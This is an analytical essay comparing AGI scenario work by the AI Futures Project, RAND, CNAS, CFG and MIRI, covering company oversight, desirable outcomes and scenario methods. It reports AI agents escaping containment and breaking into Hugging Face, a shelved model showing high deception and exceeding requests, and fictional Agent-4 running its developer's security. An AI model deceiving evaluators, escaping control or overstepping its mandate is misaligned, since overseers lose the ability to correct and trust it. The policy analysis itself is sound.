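Under commercial pressure, OpenBrain gives Agent-3-mini to outside evaluators only a week before launch. One of them retrains it on public data about biological weapons and finds that it can give amateurs alarmingly good instructions. OpenBrain relies on the model's strong resistance to jailbreaks. This works only while the weights stay on the company's servers, and China stole the previous model from those servers five months earlier.

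By September, Agent-4 handles OpenBrain's cybersecurity and much of its daily operation, and it is no longer clear that the managers run the company. *AI 2027* compares the human staff to a company's board of directors, formally in charge but barely able to follow the work. When the committee meets, the chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes, as a compromise, giving Agent-4 more safety training and monitoring while research continues at almost full speed.

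This detail shows how the actions of a few people in one company could lead the same country, with the same chips and the same rival, to either of two very different futures, though it does not make the plot more likely.

### What RAND and CNAS say about companies

The American company in Two Moonshots appears only in the second turn, when it announces AGI and asks for help. Predd and colleagues report that the players wanted the expertise to check such claims and a framework for dealing with AI developers as the technology became more powerful. Girven lists both needs among the exercise's recurring themes.

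Players of Robot Insurgency had a similar problem, since their briefing left out who had made the rogue agents. According to Smith and colleagues, the players wanted to trace the agents' "origin or owner" and noted that the government would depend on the owners of affected networks to learn what the agents were doing. Some suggested a rapid partnership with AI companies, which might have better tools than the government.

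RAND could test how much inside information matters by changing the second turn of Two Moonshots. Some groups would hear the company's request as written, while others would also learn that its safety team disputes the claim of AGI and that its researchers have been using the model for four months. A handful of runs would be weak evidence about real officials, but they would show whether these facts changed any participant's advice.

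Outside its exercises, RAND has paid much more attention to companies. Its 2023 scenarios already distinguished a world in which American companies control AI from one in which the US government does. In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) state that the companies developing and deploying AI are closest to where the risks originate. They recommend that leading developers maintain separate risk teams, have formal routes for raising concerns with senior managers, and write safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

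In CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), Geoffrey Gertz and Emily Kilcrease write that people concerned with AI and national security have given "only limited attention" to how AI companies plan to make money. When they do consider it, they mostly ask whether competition leads companies to cut corners on safety. Gertz and Kilcrease argue that the type of customer also matters. Governments and large firms tend to be cautious buyers, so they may reward safety. Consumers often cannot tell how safe a product is, and may not bear the cost if it harms somebody else.

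A company can also use its AI internally, with no customer to object. Gertz and Kilcrease warn that internal use hides risks from the government, and they recommend requiring companies to disclose certain severe risks, particularly those from such use. They add that a company with a near-monopoly might become too big to fail, which would weaken the government's power over it. CNAS later based *Sovereign Agents* on company incidents. According to CNAS's *Featured Reports*, *Sovereign Agents* begins with disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta that their agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests in summer 2026.

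The criticism therefore applies to the scenarios but not to the institutions, because RAND and CNAS have already published much of what a writer would need to put a realistic company into a crisis exercise. *Superpowers and AGI* could draw on the same material. Stokes's proposed tracking system would measure the inputs to AGI and the performance of the best models, but an official could not learn from those figures that a company's safety team wanted to stop.

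### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Events at the leading companies in 2026 often depended on such details. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company did not find out for a week, according to Fortune (2026). An unreleased model that OpenAI has not publicly named played a key role. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring, and held back certain larger runs for longer, restarting one on 28 August.

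Anthropic did not slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic defended its safeguards as solid enough, days before OpenAI announced in August that it was pausing some work. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. America's two leading AI companies had answered the same question differently within a week. A scenario in which "the United States" decides whether to slow down cannot show that difference.

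In late September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) says the company had planned to launch it in October and expected it to do more complex work with less human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception, Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. It was also willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking back.

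OpenAI gave up a launch that was only weeks away, without a government order, which is evidence against the view that commercial pressure always wins. But cancelling a launch does not by itself stop a company's researchers from using the model, and OpenBrain never releases Agent-4. OpenAI says it now has an alignment evaluation that can also block internal use. That would be a valuable safeguard against a model like Agent-4 if the evaluation could catch a misaligned model that is trying to pass it.

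Less than two weeks later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company called it a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. The three gave a different account, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Kelvin Chan, Associated Press, 2026). Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI denies that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but has not said exactly what the researchers did.

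Outsiders cannot tell from this which account is right. Both could be partly true, if the company sincerely considered the disclosure a leak and its staff considered it a duty. But the three researchers feared that the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement, and if they are right, evaluators will learn less from OpenAI's staff. *AI 2027* describes well a conflict that the dispute also exposes, which is that strict secrecy helps keep a model from foreign spies but makes it easier to punish an employee who warns somebody.

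Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment raise a similar problem. The company said the evidence it removed could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, since a rival could learn a good deal from reading which methods worked. But because of the redactions, readers have to trust METR's judgement, and METR could see only what Anthropic chose to show it. A government that read the published version would know that Anthropic had accelerated but not much about why.

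Formal control of a company also matters, and shareholders do not always hold it. At Anthropic, a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board.

An official who wanted Anthropic to stop using a model might therefore gain little by alarming its investors. The official would have to persuade the trustees or directors, or find a legal power to compel the company. The arrangement should also reduce pressure from investors to release models early, though Anthropic still needs revenue and has competitors. But voting rights mainly determine who appoints directors and approves major decisions, not which employees can give an unreleased model instructions or change its training. That access might matter more in a crisis lasting a few days.

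### Whether a government could simply take over

A national-security analyst could reply that governments can override companies in a crisis, and *AI 2027* partly supports this. OpenBrain keeps the White House informed because it is one of the few actors that could stop the company, and in the slowdown ending the President closes five companies' AGI projects. Company details also go out of date quickly. *AI 2027* gave OpenBrain a clear lead over its American competitors, but by the start of 2026 the AI Futures Project saw several companies competing for first place.

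Rapid change is a good reason to leave out company names and personal quarrels, but a much weaker reason to leave out unreleased models or disputed test results, because whichever company leads in 2028 will have those too.

Even with the legal power to override a company, a government would also find it hard to do so. *AI 2027* describes the White House considering replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backing down after intense protests by employees. Similarly, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. A government can seize a data centre, but it cannot easily make researchers stay and explain how the models work. If an AI like Agent-4 already ran the company's security, the government's orders might also have to pass through systems that the AI controlled.

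For the reply to hold, a government would need to know several things before the crisis began:

- which models the company has, including unreleased ones, what they can do and where copies are running
- what the safety tests found, with enough of the evidence for the government's own experts to disagree with the company
- who can instruct the models, change their training or copy their weights, and who could shut them down
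- which employees the government could not do without, and whether they would work for it
- how quickly the company would notice a theft or an escape.

The disclosure rule that Gertz and Kilcrease recommend would cover some of this, and the risk teams that Cibralic and colleagues propose would give officials somebody to call. But a company cannot disclose what it has not noticed, and OpenAI took a week to discover what its agents had done to Hugging Face. In Robot Insurgency, the news that rogue agents have spread around the world comes only a week after the first unexplained attack.

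## What each group counts as a good outcome

If a government took over the leading AI company in time, it would control the most powerful technology in the world. RAND and the AI Futures Project would judge that result very differently. The table compares the best futures in four of the five cases. It omits RAND's crisis exercises because they stop before any ending.

| Best future | Who holds power | Does AI stay under human control? | Can people reverse mistakes? | How people outside the leading state fare |
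|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's New '90s | The US government, working with American companies | Yes, by assumption | Hardly, since no other country can challenge Washington | They get the access that Washington allows |
| RAND's Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The United States and its allies | Yes, by assumption | More easily, since several countries have AGI | Allies share the gains, while rivals are short of chips |
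| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | A committee of 10 to 20 Americans | Yes, if the alignment work succeeded | No | They join a world government under American control |
| *AI 2040*, Plan A | Many governments and dozens of companies, with the US and China setting the limits | Yes until about 2040, when aligned AIs get the final say over nuclear weapons | Mostly, until 2040 | They get a share of the wealth but hardly any vote |
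| CNAS's managed rivalry | The United States and China | Mostly assumed | Partly, if the two avoid war | They can choose between suppliers of AI |

All of these futures depend on people controlling or aligning AI. They differ much more in who holds power and whether anyone could take it away from them.

### American control as a gain and as a danger

RAND's "New '90s" scenario and the slowdown ending of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* both concentrate power in American hands. RAND classifies its scenario as a gain for the United States, while the AI Futures Project treats its ending as a danger.

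Pavel and colleagues classify a future by whether American power has grown relative to other countries since before AGI. This treats the United States as a single actor. If the president and a dozen executives kept all the new power for themselves, American power would have grown just as much, and the future would stay in the same cell of the grid.

The AI Futures Project judges an outcome by how many people hold power and whether anyone could remove them. It added the slowdown ending to *AI 2027* to show "a more hopeful way things could end", but by July 2026 the group was less hopeful. The opening of *AI 2040* describes the two possible results of the race in *AI 2027* as extinction and irreversible concentration of power, and presents Plan A as what should happen instead. Even if companies align their AIs, it argues, a tiny group or a single person would control the world's only army of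 superintelligences for some months. The AIs would offer their owners options, some of which would amount to taking over the world.

RAND's researchers once used a similar standard. Their interview script lists a draft future called "The SuperAGIPower" under "Governance Loses". In it, one country or alliance harnesses AGI and leaves everyone else out. RAND later counted a quite similar future, The New '90s, as a gain, although in that one Washington may choose to share the benefits.

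Part of the disagreement is about what the AI can do. A government with human-level AGI probably still needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey, while a committee with superintelligence and robots may not need anyone else. AGI is also spread somewhat more widely within the United States in The New '90s, because small companies as well as large ones use the new data centres. RAND's classification is therefore reasonable if AI stays near human level for many years. If superintelligence soon follows, The New '90s could turn into the slowdown ending, and the grid would still show an American gain.

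Many Americans would reply that their government, unlike China's, answers to voters. This is a good reason to prefer American control to Chinese control, but AGI could make the American government less accountable to voters. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo argues that people who lose their jobs also lose political power, because a government has less reason to care about citizens who are "just mouths to feed". The New '90s avoids this problem only by assuming that the government keeps its legitimacy.

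### The AGI Rideout strategy

Frelinger and Mueller, also at RAND, set a more modest aim than national advantage. Under their AGI Rideout strategy, the United States would try to avoid strategic disaster however AGI develops and leave its leaders as many long-term options as possible, without trying to win the race to AGI or slow it down. They argue that an all-out race is dangerous because it rests on the belief that the winner will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

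The strategy draws on the developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. A country that can "ride out" a nuclear attack, meaning absorb it and still retaliate, has less reason to fire first in a panic. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, which would deter attacks and keep them from disrupting American progress. They also want the country to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, which may change quickly.

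*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes a similar approach, based on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. It is a reply to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want great powers to deter each other from dangerous AI projects by threatening sabotage.

Plan A and Rideout both aim to keep options open. Rideout would do this by making AI infrastructure harder to destroy, whereas Plan A would make new data centres easy for a rival to destroy. A government could hardly do both with the same data centre, but it could combine Plan A with other parts of Rideout, such as better defences against AI-enabled weapons.

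The United States could start Rideout alone, without a treaty or inspectors, and most of the work would still be useful if AGI took until 2045. Its weakness is that it does not slow AI development. On the timetable of *AI 2027*, leaders who had preserved their options would have only months to use them. Frelinger and Mueller also direct the strategy mainly at conflict between states. Making the American AI industry harder for China to disable might also make it harder for Americans to shut down if their own AI went rogue.

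Alexander explains on Astral Codex Ten why the delay under Plan A should last decades at most. The deal could collapse, or a secret project could catch up. Chips and algorithms would also keep improving, until a university's computers might be enough to train a dangerous AI and inspectors could no longer find every project. Meanwhile, the world would still face nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that aligned AI might reduce.

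Suppose, for example, that the other dangers carry a 0.2 per cent chance of catastrophe each year. A ten-year delay then adds about 2 percentage points of risk, which is well worth accepting if the delay cuts the risk from AI from 50 to 15 per cent. A fifty-year delay adds nearly 10 points, so the extra forty years would have to cut the risk from AI by about another 8 points to be worthwhile.

Plan A is also reversible only until the plan ends. Once aligned AIs have the final say over nuclear weapons, they could refuse a launch order from a leader attempting a coup. But if the alignment research had missed something, people might have no way to take that authority back. In the slowdown ending, people hand control to superintelligence after months of safety work, while Plan A allows about a decade. Both eventually depend entirely on people being right that the AIs are aligned.

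### What national advantage measures well and badly

A government's analysts are supposed to ask how events will affect their country, and relative power matters even to people who care mostly about safety. In Alexander's example, the American economy grows by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent. Both countries become enormously rich, but if they start out equal, the American economy is about nine times as large after ten years, and the United States could easily crush China. China might reasonably fear that outcome. It also matters which state gains influence, because in RAND's Authoritarian Advantage scenario, AGI helps governments find and repress dissidents with almost perfect accuracy.

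A country can gain relative power while its people become worse off. Suppose AI accidents shrink the American economy from $30 trillion to $27 trillion and China's from $20 trillion to $14 trillion. Both countries are poorer, but the United States has gained by this measure because its economy has gone from 1.5 to 1.9 times the size of China's. The reverse could happen in Cold War 2. Americans might become twice as rich, but RAND would still class the result as a gain for U.S. adversaries if China caught up.

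*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), also from RAND, offers a better national standard. Jackson argues that countries are competing over the long term as well as the short term, and that long-term success depends on the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that serious accidents are normal in complex technological systems. If a reckless country gains 10 per cent of GDP a year from AI but loses 6 per cent to such harms, while a careful one gains 7 and loses 1, the careful country comes out ahead because safety has helped it compete.

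Jackson's standard works for damage that a country can subtract and recover from. It works badly for extinction, which ends the marathon for everyone.

### What survival leaves open

If extinction is a real possibility, avoiding it has to come first, because nobody can enjoy a national advantage or correct a mistake afterwards. But survival alone is a very low standard, since even a permanent global dictatorship would meet it.

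A focus on survival can also excuse harmful choices as the lesser evil. The AI Futures Project suspects that the heads of the leading AI companies reason this way, each trusting himself with immense power more than his rivals or Xi Jinping. It rejects their conclusion because it thinks a race among such people still has a frighteningly high chance of ending in extinction or dictatorship. Yet Kokotajlo defends Plan A, with its roughly 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, by arguing that every alternative he knows of is worse. His argument is more convincing than theirs because he invites others to propose something better and would spread power instead of keeping it, but like theirs it depends on having compared the alternatives correctly.

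Plan A tries to prevent dictatorship by spreading AI among many companies. Kokotajlo expects AI to become an ordinary product with many similar versions, and compares the published information about each version's values to the ingredient label on food. A company that secretly trained its chatbot to favour one political party would be much easier to catch, and voters could switch to another chatbot.

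*AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence*, a proposal for cooperation between states, warns that power can become concentrated inside each state even if all states have equally good AI, because automation weakens democratic accountability. This applies to Plan A, in which most Americans end up living on the government's dividend instead of wages. They are enormously wealthy but can no longer pressure the government by going on strike.

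### Most of the world's people

About four-fifths of the world's people live outside the United States and China. In The New '90s, Washington decides what access they have to AGI. In Authoritarian Advantage, Latin America, Africa and the Middle East appear only as places where China's influence spreads, and Pavel and colleagues do not discuss whether people there are better or worse off.

Plan A offers other countries more. If they follow the rules, they get access to the AIs, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. But Alexander describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", and calls their inclusion a nice gesture that "isn't strictly necessary", since no other country can do much with AI. He also assumes that the United States and China can control the chip factories because the factories are on their own territory or in "client states kept on very short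 leashes", a description that people in Taiwan might dispute.

CNAS considers other countries' choices mainly as part of America's competition with China. Predd and colleagues want to preserve meaningful human agency, which is the broadest standard on the national-security side. It includes everyone in principle but leaves open who would speak for them.

In "A bright winter", a hopeful European scenario from CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures*, American investment stalls and Europe builds on open-source AI. Smaller, cheaper models run locally and suit particular languages and communities. By 2029 this slower, decentralised technology may have brought more trust and wider access. Europe does well largely because the scenario assumes that AI runs out of good training data and hits a hard ceiling, but the rapid progress of 2026 makes that look unlikely.

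Someone in Brazil or Indonesia might rank RAND's futures differently than an American official would. In Cold War 2, the United States and China compete for influence abroad with investment, infrastructure and partnerships, and each tries to lock other countries into its own AGI. The loss of America's clear economic and military edge might not trouble Brazil at all, and its government could use the competition to bargain for better terms, which it could not do under American dominance in The New '90s. But Brazil would also face a greater risk of a war between the two powers, and might prefer The New '90s for that reason.

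## Why the two groups write about AGI differently

The two groups' scenarios differ in form, which a reader would probably notice before any difference of opinion. The AI Futures Project tends to write one long story with dates, votes and leaked memos, while RAND tends to write several short outlines and let readers judge which could come true. Each form makes certain mistakes easy, and some of the apparent disagreement about AGI comes from the choice of form.

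### What a detailed story costs, and what it buys

If a story has seven independent steps, each 70 per cent likely, the chance that all of them happen is only about 8 per cent (0.7⁷), even if a reader finds every step plausible.

The steps of a story often depend on each other. In *AI 2027*, strong research feedback makes many later events more likely. Suppose the feedback has an even chance of being strong, and each of the seven steps has a 95 per cent chance if it is strong and 45 per cent if it is weak. Each step still has a 70 per cent chance overall, but the chance of the complete story rises to about 35 per cent. A critic of such a story should therefore focus on the shared cause.

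A short outline is more likely to come true than a detailed scenario, mainly because it contains fewer specific claims. RAND's Cold War 2 scenario would be right whether a company or the army developed China's AGI, and whether it arrived in 2028 or 2045.

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that detail helps to find faults in a plan, and gives an example from the team's own work. In the story that became *AI 2040*, the team wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder, but then realised that much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist yet. They added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story, which also changed what they thought governments should do now. Someone who had only written "the two countries agree to a pause" could easily have missed the problem.

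Retraining is another example. Workers displaced by earlier machines eventually found new kinds of jobs, so a government might plan to retrain people who lose their jobs to AGI. Someone writing a story about this has to decide which jobs those people move to. If office workers take up manual work, the writer then has to decide how long automated researchers would need to build robots that can do it too. Retraining looks much less promising after working through a few such questions.

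The team also asks whether the world in a story is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. Someone who writes about a safety treaty, for example, has to explain why its signatories are not looking for ways out. One reader objected that leaders such as Donald Trump often act on ego or whim. The AI Futures Project agreed that the real world may not be in equilibrium. It considers a plan weaker if a major actor has to act against its incentives, but does not reject the plan if there is a good argument that the actor would do so.

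These findings can hold even if a story's details turn out to be wrong. A treaty would need a way to check compliance whether talks began in 2028 or 2035, and no matter who was president. A story with specific dates also lets its authors score their own predictions, as Lifland and Kokotajlo did for 2025.

But a story tests a policy only against the world it describes. The AI Futures Project uses *AI 2027* to criticise AI liability, meaning laws that make developers pay for the harm their systems cause. The threat of a lawsuit would hardly matter to OpenBrain when it has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with DeepCent two months behind. The AI Futures Project concedes that liability could be more useful if the main danger were misuse, because the courts would still be there to make the company pay. In RAND's Wild Frontier, where cheap AGI spreads to criminals and radicals, the same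 law might look sensible.

The team admits several other drawbacks. A long story takes time to read, and it does not show which parts its authors are sure of, because nobody wants to write "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI". Writing one can also make its authors more confident without resolving their confusion about the parts they glossed over. Psychologists have found that people rate events as more likely when they can easily imagine them, an effect called the simulation heuristic. People who have spent a year imagining one future in detail are presumably especially prone to it.

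### What a set of outlines can miss

A set of scenarios avoids relying on one course of events, but it may not include what actually happens. The choice of scenarios matters a great deal, and authors seldom explain it in detail. An exception is the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, the set that includes the hopeful European scenario "A bright winter".

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) built its scenarios from nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents can at least triple the speed of AI research. Of the 512 possible combinations of answers, CFG discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, then grouped the rest into ten narratives. After comments from outside experts, it revised these into five scenarios with two endings each.

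CFG left out worlds in which anyone can download very powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows. It did so to keep the number of scenarios manageable and because it thought misuse was more relevant to policymakers, not because it considered the omitted worlds unlikely. This omission may make freely downloadable models look more dangerous than CFG believes they are.

CFG also rejected a scenario in which the United States and China enter an arms race without automated AI research, because it thought neither government would make AI a high enough priority. RAND would probably disagree, since only one of its eight futures depends on AI speeding up AI research.

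A third exclusion seems to be a mistake. CFG assumed that, without an international agreement, no developer could be at least a year ahead of all its competitors while the leading American developer was less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. But both could be true if the developer in front were Chinese. That would be close to RAND's Authoritarian Advantage, one of the futures American officials fear most.

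CFG decided not to give its scenarios probabilities because it wanted policymakers to think about each possibility and the decisions that could lead to it. Readers therefore cannot tell how likely it is that none of the scenarios will happen. Five mutually exclusive scenarios with a 12 per cent chance each would leave a 40 per cent chance of some other outcome, but at 19 per cent each they would leave only a 5 per cent chance.

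Sets of scenarios also go out of date. The British Government Office for Science published one in 2023 and has since replaced it to reflect later developments. The office's *AI Scenarios 2030* says that the real future will include elements from each of the five new scenarios. That is probably true, but it means that almost nothing could prove the set wrong.

The two forms have begun to converge. The AI Futures Project recommends writing many scenarios with different starting conditions, so that nobody relies too much on one, and has added short scenarios to *AI 2040* for four rival plans. CFG describes each of its futures year by year because AI can change so much in one year. It lists Kokotajlo's 2021 essay as a model for its scenarios, along with work by RAND and the oil company Shell.

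The forms also suit different tasks. The AI Futures Project distinguishes scenario scrutiny, which tests and improves one plan, from scenario planning, which explores several possible futures and prepares for them. A government needs both, since a plan can work well in one future and fail in the others.

### Four cases that mix the two approaches

Four cases show that profession does not fully explain the differences. If it did, people who advise governments on security would write sets of scenarios about rival states, and AI-safety researchers would write date-by-date stories about misaligned AI.

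| Case | Authors' background | Form | How far AI gets | Danger they stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian government workshop | Policy foresight and national security | Five scenarios for 2030 | Superintelligence in three of the five | Rogue AI, war and tyranny |
| Centre for Future Generations | Policy foresight and AI research | Five scenarios with two endings each | From a plateau to an intelligence explosion | Varies with the scenario |
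| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | AI safety | Four undated outlines | Superintelligence, perhaps in the 2020s or 2030s | Loss of control |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | AI safety at OpenAI | One argued forecast | AGI by about 2027, then superintelligence | China getting there first |

The Canadian case began with a one-day workshop in Ottawa in March 2025. Its hosts were the Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from AI companies. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) concludes that governments must prepare for the possibility of AGI or superintelligence within five years. Duncan Cass-Beggs used to run strategic foresight at the OECD, and the paper uses a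 conventional foresight method. He and Matthew da Mota combined five rates of progress, two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers. They chose five of the 30 combinations, favouring extreme ones because governments tend to neglect them.

Their conclusions are much closer to those of AI-safety researchers. If a superintelligence escapes control, they write, "the AI is the enemy", rather than a tool for defeating one. They recommend that nobody build AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has found the risk tolerable. They consider controllable superintelligence highly unlikely on short timelines, but include it among their scenarios because some companies and policymakers are hoping for it.

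Cass-Beggs and da Mota also don't treat AGI as a separate stage. They expect it to last only briefly, because anyone with one AGI could run many fast copies of it and soon reach superintelligence. Stokes, who also writes for governments, devotes his whole paper to the AGI stage. All three have similar professions, so the difference comes largely from what they expect AI to do.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), outlines four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and lists about 400 research questions, partly for the American national-security community. It rates each response on four dangers but does not tell a story or make a dated forecast.

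| Response | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government or values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries build the ability to halt AI together, then use it | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| The US government races to control advanced AI | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies continue with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries slow one another down by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

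The team considers every option except the halt reckless. Its main argument against an American government project is that the project would have to do seven difficult things: keep its lead, keep AI from terrorists, avoid war, overcome any technical limits, avoid building misaligned AI, turn its lead into a decisive advantage and prevent anyone from using the project to seize power. Readers can overlook how many conditions must hold in a short outline as easily as in a story. If each condition had a 70 per cent chance of being met, and all were independent, as assumed before, the project would have about an 8 per cent chance of success.

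The same is true of the plan MIRI prefers. Governments would have to agree on the danger, monitor chips, catch violators and perhaps maintain the halt for decades. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* concedes that this would be difficult to implement and is not a complete strategy. The ratings compare the dangers of each response once governments have adopted it, so they do not show which one a government has the best chance of carrying out.

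Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence before he wrote *Situational Awareness* in 2024. He considers AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and expects AI to automate AI research soon afterwards, a timetable close to that of *AI 2027*. But he wants the United States to win, and expects its government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. MIRI used his account as one of its sources for the American government project, the response it rates worst on loss of control, war and lasting bad government.

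Aschenbrenner thinks misalignment is a serious problem that researchers can solve, and that a comfortable American lead would give them time to do so. MIRI's team regards loss of control as the default result of building superintelligence in the near future. The team shares his professional background and expects AI to progress at a similar speed, but it recommends nearly the opposite policy because it expects alignment to be much harder.

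CFG's scenarios are mixed in a different way, because CFG does not choose between the two views. In its "Plateau" scenario, defence analysts stop expecting AI to give either superpower a decisive military edge. At the other extreme, automated research leads to superintelligence.

These cases show that profession does not determine what people write about AGI, but because they are exceptions, they reveal little about how strong its influence usually is. The cases are also not independent, since the experts who advised CFG included Kokotajlo and Lifland from the AI Futures Project, Jeff Alstott from RAND, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota. Some of the mixing of the two groups' ideas may come from people reading one another's drafts.

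### The reader who has to act

The best-documented reason for the difference is that the groups write for different readers. Mitre and Predd describe RAND's initiative as meant to help the US government. In replies to readers on the AI Futures Project's blog, Kokotajlo said his first priority was being correct, his second was explaining the ideas clearly and engagingly to a wide audience, and reaching particular powerful groups was "maybe third".

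Much of the difference in form comes from who the intended readers are. A busy official can read a table of eight futures in a few minutes, while a story is better at holding the attention of someone who has no duty to read it. The intended reader can also determine what a scenario leaves out. GO-Science wanted its scenarios to help officials test policies, so it included no new British government policies.

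Authors may also stress the dangers their readers can act on, though this is an inference. The US government can use diplomats, spies, export controls and armed forces against a rival state, but it has much less influence over how a company trains its next model. An adviser who wants to recommend something useful may therefore give more space to China without believing China is the greater danger.

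### Deep uncertainty and betting odds

The groups also inherited different ideas about how to study the future. *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (Tetlock and Scoblic, 2021) describes scenario planners as people who think there are too many possible futures to assign probabilities, so they ask only whether a future is plausible. Forecasters prefer probabilities. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) explicitly takes the scenario planners' approach, describing its scenarios as an aid to decisions under deep uncertainty.

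According to an article in Lawfare, the US government traditionally relies on expert analysis, scenario exercises and war games, and its forecasting remains underdeveloped. Yet in 1973 Henry Kissinger described policymaking as "making complicated bets about the future" and said it would help to have the odds.

Planners also have a good reason to study futures they do not expect. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* notes that revolutions in the Arab world drew President Obama back into the Middle East when he was trying to leave, and that Russia's invasion of Ukraine upset President Biden's hopes for stable relations with Moscow. In both cases, policymakers had seen many of the underlying trends but had not planned for the most difficult outcomes. Planners who remember those failures may care more about finding the dangerous scenarios than about estimating which is most likely.

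But the two groups don't always differ in method. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, from the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that AI governance researchers should use scenario planning because neither AI expertise nor forecasting produces reliable predictions about AI. And RAND has its own forecasting programme.

*A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) proposes combining the two approaches. RAND's forecasters later tried this with the forecasting site Metaculus. Their five-step method, *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, brings together subject experts, forecasters and the people who will use the results. It concentrates on the drivers of change that are both important to a policy and very uncertain, because a forecast is most valuable when the answer could change a decision. For example, a government that would prepare differently for automated AI research should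 pay for a forecast of when it will arrive, which would be much more useful than a forecast of whether more people will use chatbots next year.

Differences in method explain quite well why many national-security scenarios lack dates and probabilities. They do not explain why an author puts China or a misaligned AI at the centre, since either can appear in a single story or a set of scenarios.

### Training and working experience

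There is some direct evidence that people's careers affect how they respond to AI. At the end of the Ottawa workshop, one participant remarked that "tech people feel guilty, but intel people just engage with the risks". Intelligence officers are used to thinking about terrible things other people might do, whereas AI researchers may feel partly responsible for the danger. The remark is only one person's impression, though, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota do not compare the two groups' recommendations.

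National loyalty also seems to have mattered. Workshop participants discussed an American and a Chinese version of a single controllable superintelligence. They debated whether the American one might solve many of the world's problems, though they also feared that a rival would start a nuclear war to stop it. They identified no benefits in the Chinese version, and some called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen". Some described the United States as Canada's ally and expected its values to reduce the danger. Since the technology was the same in both versions, much of the difference in their reactions must come from whom they trusted.

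Kokotajlo gives a more personal reason for his choice of work. When a reader urged him to start an advocacy organisation, he answered that his skill was thinking about the future and trying to predict it, and that others would be better at advocacy. This explains his decision to write forecasts more than it explains their content.

Training and beliefs about AI can have separate effects on a person's views. *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (Beall, 2025), a speech by a former Pentagon official to technologists and policymakers, describes two races, one against China and the other towards superintelligence. Beall thinks AGI matters more than competition with China, and that the United States may have only about three years to prepare. As one would expect from his career, he wants tighter export controls, missile defences and a Defense Department that is "twice as lethal at half the cost". But he also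 calls for a treaty with China, because he believes countries can only survive a race to AGI, not win it. His experience seems to have influenced which remedies he thinks of first, while his beliefs about AI influenced how he ranks the dangers.

### What people are willing to say in public

Some authors may also avoid subjects that would make them look foolish. An analyst who depends on the trust of generals and ministers has more to lose from a story about killer AI than a blogger does. Kokotajlo told a reader that being prestigious did not seem to be his comparative advantage, and that famous scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio already lend prestige to the same concerns.

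National-security authors may have left out an AI takeover for fear of ridicule, but this is speculation, since none in these cases admits to it. There is better evidence that people once kept the subject out of government for another reason. Beall told his audience that many people, including some in the room, used to think that discussing AGI in Washington was dangerous because it might speed up the race they feared. He thinks this is partly why so many officials did not know that AGI might be close. If he is right, early government scenarios neglected misalignment partly because the people most worried about it stayed away.

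Fear of ridicule has become a weaker explanation for the difference. RAND published The AGI Coup and ran Robot Insurgency in 2025, and Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu joined a Federation of American Scientists discussion of loss of control. In Canada, the Network for Strategic Analysis (2026) reports that more than thirty members of parliament and senators from different parties have called superintelligence a national-security priority. The same report still adds that the risks it describes "are not science fiction stories imported into policy", which suggests that some fear of ridicule remains.

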